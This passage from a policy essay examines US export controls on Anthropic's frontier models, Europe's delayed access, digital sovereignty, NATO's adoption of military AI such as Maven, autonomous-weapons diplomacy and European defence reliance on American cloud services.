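US organisations were the first to regain access to the stronger model, Mythos 5. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to supply it to a list of approved organisations, and the company restored it to some in the US. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the US government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and a share of its computing power for testing. The stricter filter also applied to European users, but in its account of the settlement, Anthropic does not mention any European government taking part.

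ENISA waited until September for access to Anthropic's Mythos 5. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that Regnier confirmed on 10 September that the agency had received the model and was testing it. ENISA did not get the newer version, 5.1, according to Techzine.

The American order cannot explain all of this delay, since the controls had ended ten weeks earlier. OpenAI gave ENISA its powerful new model, GPT-6 Astra, within about a week of releasing it, as The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* points out. Anthropic had said in June that it was still coordinating with Washington on access for international partners, and the EU also had to make security arrangements. It is hard to tell which of these delayed access. Either way, a European public agency's access depended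 on what each American company was willing or able to offer.

### Whether the order targeted Europe

Christakis argues that the "kill switch" label is wrong. According to the press reports he relies on, the government first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for everyone, Americans included. When it decided to force the company to act, export control was the strongest tool immediately available, and export control law distinguishes between Americans and foreigners. Other laws were a poor fit; emergency economic powers, for instance, require the president to declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The nationality rule therefore probably came from the statute, and in effect it took the models away from Americans as well.

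This is convincing about the government's motive on 12 June, but less so about the next two weeks, when Washington turned down Britain's request and then let selected American organisations back in before any European ones. That may have been ordinary caution, but it still favoured Americans. Christakis himself criticises the nationality rule as a security filter, because it shut out a French engineer defending a hospital but not an American criminal.

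A European hospital or bank also has to plan for losing a service, whatever the reason. Verdi imagined an American president using technology to punish Europe, but the official worry behind both the chip caps and the June order was China. Europeans were affected because the controls were broad. A friendlier European policy towards Washington might not have prevented either measure.

### The case against going it alone

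Critics of sovereignty say it would cost too much. Verdi agrees that owning every layer would be prohibitively expensive, and he also thinks it would be counterproductive. Even the more limited version needs money that Europe has had trouble finding. In *Europe races to close AI gap with the US*, Kaufmann (2026) lists funding and regulation among the obstacles.

"Just enough" would not have helped much in June either. European clouds for public administration would have stayed up, but the American ones did too. Europeans lost access to a frontier model that no European company could match, and Verdi ranks Mistral last against its American rivals on tests of capability. His plan protects better against a broad shutdown of everyday services than against the loss of the best AI. A broad shutdown would be much worse, but it has not happened.

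Some Europeans responded to the order by saying they were better off without the American models. Christakis accepts that as a long-term hope but calls it bad advice for cyber defence, since banks, hospitals and power companies need the best tools available to find their weak points before attackers do. He is surely right about the next few years. Europe can pay for alternatives while still buying from America. The Commission seems to want both, judging by Regnier's call for sovereignty and von der Leyen's call for partnership in the same week.

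Verdi thinks Europe could smooth this over by not mentioning its dependence on the US when it announces new measures, though this advice seems at odds with his subtitle. He also suggests concessions, such as helping America keep its lead in the most advanced chips. He cites Galileo, on which the EU made concessions to Washington and still got its own satellite navigation system. Christakis puts more weight on procedure. According to the accounts he cites, the June order amounted to a ninety-minute ultimatum based on undisclosed evidence, and the US neither consulted nor notified its allies. An agreement to warn allies before a cut-off would cost far less than building a European equivalent of Mythos, but Europeans would have to trust Washington to keep it.

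### Trust

Franke wrote in 2021 that Europe and the United States "will eventually reverse" their loss of trust, one of the firmest statements in her brief. For a few years they seemed to be doing so. Then, in early 2026, Trump tried to annex Greenland, a territory of Denmark, which is a member of both the EU and NATO. A government that has just seen its ally claim European territory will think differently about who controls its software, even though the dispute had nothing to do with AI.

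Franke wrote "eventually" without giving a date, so Greenland does not prove her wrong. But it is evidence against treating trust and Europe's new desire for autonomy as separate problems, as she did when she called the desire for autonomy the bigger one. Each loss of trust has strengthened the case for autonomy, and European governments would probably not abandon new data centres and satellites just because relations with the United States improved. Verdi doubts that a different American president after 2028 would necessarily bring Europe relief.

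## Military AI and NATO

Franke saw defence as a promising area partly because NATO would have to deal with military AI whatever else the allies agreed on. Allied forces depend on interoperability, the ability to operate together with compatible equipment, data and procedures. If every country adopts AI separately, an American headquarters and a Polish brigade may have systems that cannot use each other's data. NATO already had staff working to keep the allies' forces compatible, so governments would not need a new forum.

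The EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS) had described the danger in more detail in 2020. Allies use a mix of old and new equipment that produces data in many different forms. The institute thought a few allies might field advanced AI while the others made do with simpler systems or specialised in a niche. In a crisis, the better-equipped countries would know more than the rest, which could slow NATO's decisions. The institute also noted that, in the public summary of its 2019 AI strategy, the Pentagon promised closer interoperability with allies but did not mention NATO or Europeans.

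Franke suggested that the US and its European allies start cooperating on military AI in sustainment rather than weapons. Sustainment is the support work that keeps forces running, such as logistics, maintenance, personnel services and health care. Governments had been discussing lethal autonomous weapon systems at the UN in Geneva since 2014, and she wrote that the US and its European allies had taken different positions. She concluded that cooperation on these weapons, "or other combat-related capabilities", did not look promising. *Path of Least Resistance*, an April 2021 study by Georgetown University's CSET, also looked to logistics and sustainment for allied cooperation.

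### Predictive maintenance

One of Franke's examples was predictive maintenance. Sensors on an aircraft record data such as temperature, pressure and vibration. A machine-learning model compares the readings with records of past flights and repairs to estimate which parts are likely to fail soon. Mechanics can then replace those parts before a failure grounds the aircraft, and avoid replacing parts that still work.

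In her June 2021 study, Franke mentions that France's Rafale fighter already used predictive maintenance. American special forces were using it on helicopters, and EUISS cites an estimate that the US Air Force could save $3-5 billion a year by extending it to every aircraft.

Allies that fly the same aircraft could gain from pooling their maintenance records, because any one part rarely fails and a small air force may not see enough failures to train a good model. But they would have to record faults in the same way. They would also have to trust whoever held the data, because maintenance records show how many of a country's aircraft can fly and how heavily it is using them.

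The F-35 fighter had already caused arguments about data sharing. Its original logistics system, ALIS, sent information about each country's aircraft to a US hub run by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. Some foreign buyers worried about how much this revealed, and a few years before Franke's paper, the Pentagon paid Lockheed to develop a way for them to withhold sensitive data. Franke called cooperation on sustainment "uncontroversial, but extremely useful". Few governments would object to a forecast that a fuel pump is about to fail, but they may well object if an ally or a foreign company sees it first.

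### The AI Partnership for Defense

Franke also advised NATO, "and possibly the EU and its member states", to join the Pentagon's new AI Partnership for Defense. Only seven of the partnership's 13 members were European, which she thought was "not constructive" for Europeans, who should be trying to harmonise their approaches across the continent.

Defense One (2020) noted that Germany was the most obvious absentee. A Pentagon official, Mark Beall, expected more countries to join and hoped the group would help allies share data and agree on how to label it. His colleague Stephanie Culberson said that even the group's conversations about ethics would lay a foundation for interoperability.

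Germany, the Netherlands and Singapore joined in May 2021, according to the Department of Defense (2021). That brought the total to 16 members, nine of them European: Britain, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden. Italy, Poland and Spain had not joined, nor had NATO or the EU as organisations. A month later Franke was more cautious about such groups, writing that it "might be advisable" for EU countries to join them, but that the EU might do better to use existing forums.

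The Partnership continued after the change of president in Washington. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office hosted the group's eleventh meeting on 25 June 2025, where members compared practical uses of AI, as CDAO (2025) reported. The Partnership still had 16 members. In August the Pentagon moved the office under its research and engineering chief, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The Pentagon does not seem to have announced a twelfth meeting. Officials have used the group to exchange advice, but there is little sign of the joint technical work that Beall had in mind, and two-thirds of NATO's members have never belonged.

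### What NATO did

NATO adopted its first AI strategy in October 2021, nine months after Franke's brief. The allies agreed on six principles for using AI in defence, including lawfulness, human responsibility and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They revised the strategy in July 2024 to address generative AI and emphasise testing more. Interoperability is a goal in both versions.

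The alliance also set up a start-up accelerator and a venture fund to bring in new technology, and both cover much more than AI. The accelerator, DIANA, dates from 2022 and now works through 16 sites, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Guidelines for Advancing Transatlantic Defense Tech Collaboration* (2026). Twenty-four allies, not including the United States, put money into the €1 billion NATO Innovation Fund.

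NATO made its most important purchase of AI in March 2025, when it signed a contract with the American company Palantir for Maven Smart System. The system is for Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations. It combines data from many sources to give commanders a shared picture of the battlefield, and helps them choose targets and plan. NATO said it bought the system only six months after stating what it needed.

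Maven grew out of an American project to analyse drone video. In 2020, EUISS cited that project as an example of how fast military AI could advance, since it went from prototype to field use and a first round of upgrades in under three years. The Pentagon still uses Maven, which CDAO describes as a platform that combines sensor data to detect objects in real time.

NATO does not appear to have bought anything comparable for maintenance or supply, the field Franke recommended, so the most visible cooperation has been in intelligence and command. One likely reason is that the allies share a command but mostly repair their own aircraft. A headquarters that directs troops from many countries needs one picture of the battlefield and can buy one system to provide it. Joint predictive maintenance would require dozens of national organisations to change how they keep records. Russia's full-scale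 invasion of Ukraine in 2022 probably also made better targeting seem more urgent than cheaper repairs.

In her June study, Franke identified the need that Maven was meant to meet, though she did not change her recommendation. She called intelligence and surveillance the "most obvious" military use of machine learning, and wrote that AI for command would matter particularly in joint operations such as NATO's.

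Maven is software that helps officers choose targets, which makes it "combat-related", though not an autonomous weapon. The allies bought it together despite their differences over autonomous weapons, so Franke was wrong to assume that those differences would hold back cooperation on combat uses in general.

### Diplomacy on autonomous weapons

Even on autonomous weapons, some European countries agreed with the United States in 2021. CSET lists France and Britain with the United States among the countries that opposed negotiating a treaty to ban such weapons in advance. France and Germany were interested in a non-binding declaration instead. The European Parliament wanted a ban, but it does not decide EU countries' defence policies.

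The US launched a declaration of that kind in February 2023. Governments that endorse it promise, among other things, to review military AI for compliance with international law, test it properly, train the people who use it and keep the ability to shut it down. The declaration bans no weapons and is not legally binding. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, including France, Germany, Britain and most other European countries. The US and most of Europe therefore did agree on combat uses of AI, though they committed to little.

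The US and Europe have since diverged on military AI. In 2023 the US joined most European countries in voting for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. In November 2025 it voted against another in the Assembly's disarmament committee, as did Russia, while 156 states, including France and Germany, voted in favour. That resolution urged governments to finish drafting the elements of a possible agreement, with a view to later negotiations. In February 2026, at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, the US declined to sign a declaration on military AI that France, Germany and Britain supported.

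Csernatoni (2026), in *The Fog of AI War*, sees a broader American retreat from limits on military AI. Her main example is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which wanted to keep guardrails against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply chain risk. Csernatoni, a fellow at the think-tank Carnegie Europe, wants the EU to set its own enforceable limits and to accept that some decisions about targets must remain slow.

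Her argument also applies to systems in which a person makes the final decision. She cites reports that Israeli analysts spent an average of 20 seconds on each target recommended by the AI system Lavender, largely to check that the person was male. NATO officers may use Maven much more carefully. But European governments that want meaningful human control would need to know how long an officer has to question a recommendation, which a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not determine.

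Franke's doubts about cooperation on autonomous weapons seemed too pessimistic in 2023 but now seem about right. The American government has changed its position more than Europe has.

### American software in European forces

Maven solves one of the problems Franke raised by giving NATO's commanders a common system, but it comes from an American company. EUISS had warned that Europeans would feel pressure to copy American technology or buy it ready-made to remain interoperable. Franke discussed both Europe's wish for digital sovereignty and NATO's need for common systems in her brief, but did not consider that they might conflict.

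In April 2026 the Future of Technology Institute (FOTI), a Brussels think-tank, tried to measure the dependence by looking at which cloud services the defence ministries and forces of the 27 EU countries and Britain use. It judged 23 of the 28 countries to be at medium or high risk of an American "kill switch", meaning that Washington might demand data from cloud companies or use sanctions to stop their services. *Europe's defence cloud reliance risks US 'kill switch,' think tank warns* (Desmarais, 2026) gives the results by country.

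| FOTI's rating | Countries | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Germany, Britain, Ireland and Portugal; Denmark and Finland; the three Baltic states; Poland, Slovakia, Hungary, Romania, the Czech Republic, Croatia and Slovenia | Direct use of American services that might not work if cut off |
| Medium risk | Belgium, France, Greece, Italy, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Spain | European contractors that use American technology |
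| Largely independent | Austria | Move to open-source software |
| Not rated | Bulgaria, Cyprus, Malta, Sweden | Too little information |

The researchers searched larger procurement notices and official defence websites for words such as "cloud", "Microsoft" and "Oracle". They call the result a conservative estimate because many contracts are secret. The study may also miss software like Maven, because the search terms Desmarais lists do not include Palantir.

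But the method can also make the danger look greater than it is, because a contract with Microsoft does not show what would stop working without the company's products. Losing the system that directs artillery could do far more harm than losing office software. *Cloud Defence, an exposed European flank*, a mailing-list post by antonio, lists the suppliers country by country. Denmark, Finland and Slovenia all use SitaWare, a Danish command system, alongside Microsoft products. FOTI still rates all three as high risk, which may be fair, but losing Microsoft's products would not necessarily leave their commanders without a command system.

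Nobody knows how long European forces could keep using American cloud services after a cut-off. FOTI's Tobias Bacherle cites a Swedish estimate that American cloud software would work for up to 30 days after sanctions, until the licences expired. *The Transatlantic Tech Clash*, a 2025 analysis from the Washington think-tank CSIS, refers to statements that cloud services would run for at least six months. Thirty days would probably be too short for diplomats to settle a dispute or for engineers to move the most important data, but six months might be enough.

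### Is there a kill switch?

American officials reject the idea of a US-controlled kill switch. Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, said in Munich in February 2026 that it was not a "credible argument". An official in his position could hardly say otherwise, but some independent experts also dislike the term. According to a comment published by RUSI, "it is not as simple as a kill switch", and most European militaries depend heavily on the US for communications, electronic warfare and ammunition in any serious conflict.

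That is a good reason to doubt the rumours, which CSIS describes, of a switch that could disable Europe's F-35s, but it is less reassuring about Europe's dependence on the US. The US could refuse export licences for military technology, and even Sweden's Gripen fighter contains parts that need them. It could also stop sharing intelligence, as it briefly did with Ukraine in 2025, when the satellite company Maxar reportedly restricted Ukrainian access to its images. The order of June 2026 against two of Anthropic's models showed how quickly Washington could cut off commercial software too.

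Europe also has some leverage over the US. European companies make parts for the F-35, and American arms manufacturers would hate to lose their European customers. CSIS still thinks the US has far more leverage.

Many European officers would nevertheless rather keep the American systems. One unnamed military official told the Financial Times that talk of technological sovereignty was "not realistic or helpful." Gizmodo's *Military Leaders Warn European War on American Big Tech Comes With Real Security Risks* reports the officials' argument that laws against American technology could leave gaps in Europe's defences and weaken its intelligence. In September 2026 defence officials estimated that European cloud and AI technology was eight to ten years behind America's, according to IO+'s *EU wants to exclude U.S. tech. Defense warns of risks* (2026). These officials know the systems well, but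 people who have spent years building a force around American equipment may overestimate how hard it would be to change.

Governments can replace some American suppliers and keep others. Jarnecki, in *European Cloud Adoption for National Security*, a 2025 RUSI paper funded by Amazon Web Services, accepts that some dependence is inevitable and wants governments to choose suppliers according to how sensitive the data is and how much harm losing the service would do. Amazon benefits from the view that Europe should not abandon American suppliers altogether, but the advice is sensible. A ministry can buy ordinary office software from an American company and still run its most important command systems itself.

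The Dutch defence ministry is already working with the telecoms company KPN and the French contractor Thales on a cloud without American providers. Austria's armed forces reportedly moved 16,000 workstations off Microsoft Office in 2025. The European Defence Agency is planning a larger project, a military data-sharing platform free of American dependencies by 2030, according to The Brussels Times' *US tech 'kill switch' risks undermining majority of EU defence systems* (2026).

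Such projects could revive the problem that Franke wanted NATO to solve, because European and American forces would still need to exchange data quickly in a war. The allies have only begun to examine how separate national clouds would affect this. RUSI's *Cloud Interoperability Between Allies During Crisis* draws on a four-hour exercise in London in September 2025, in which 13 people from government and industry, including American cloud companies, discussed how to balance sovereignty against military effectiveness. The European platform could give Europeans control of their data and protect them against an American cut-off, but it would make working with American forces harder unless it uses formats that NATO's systems can read.
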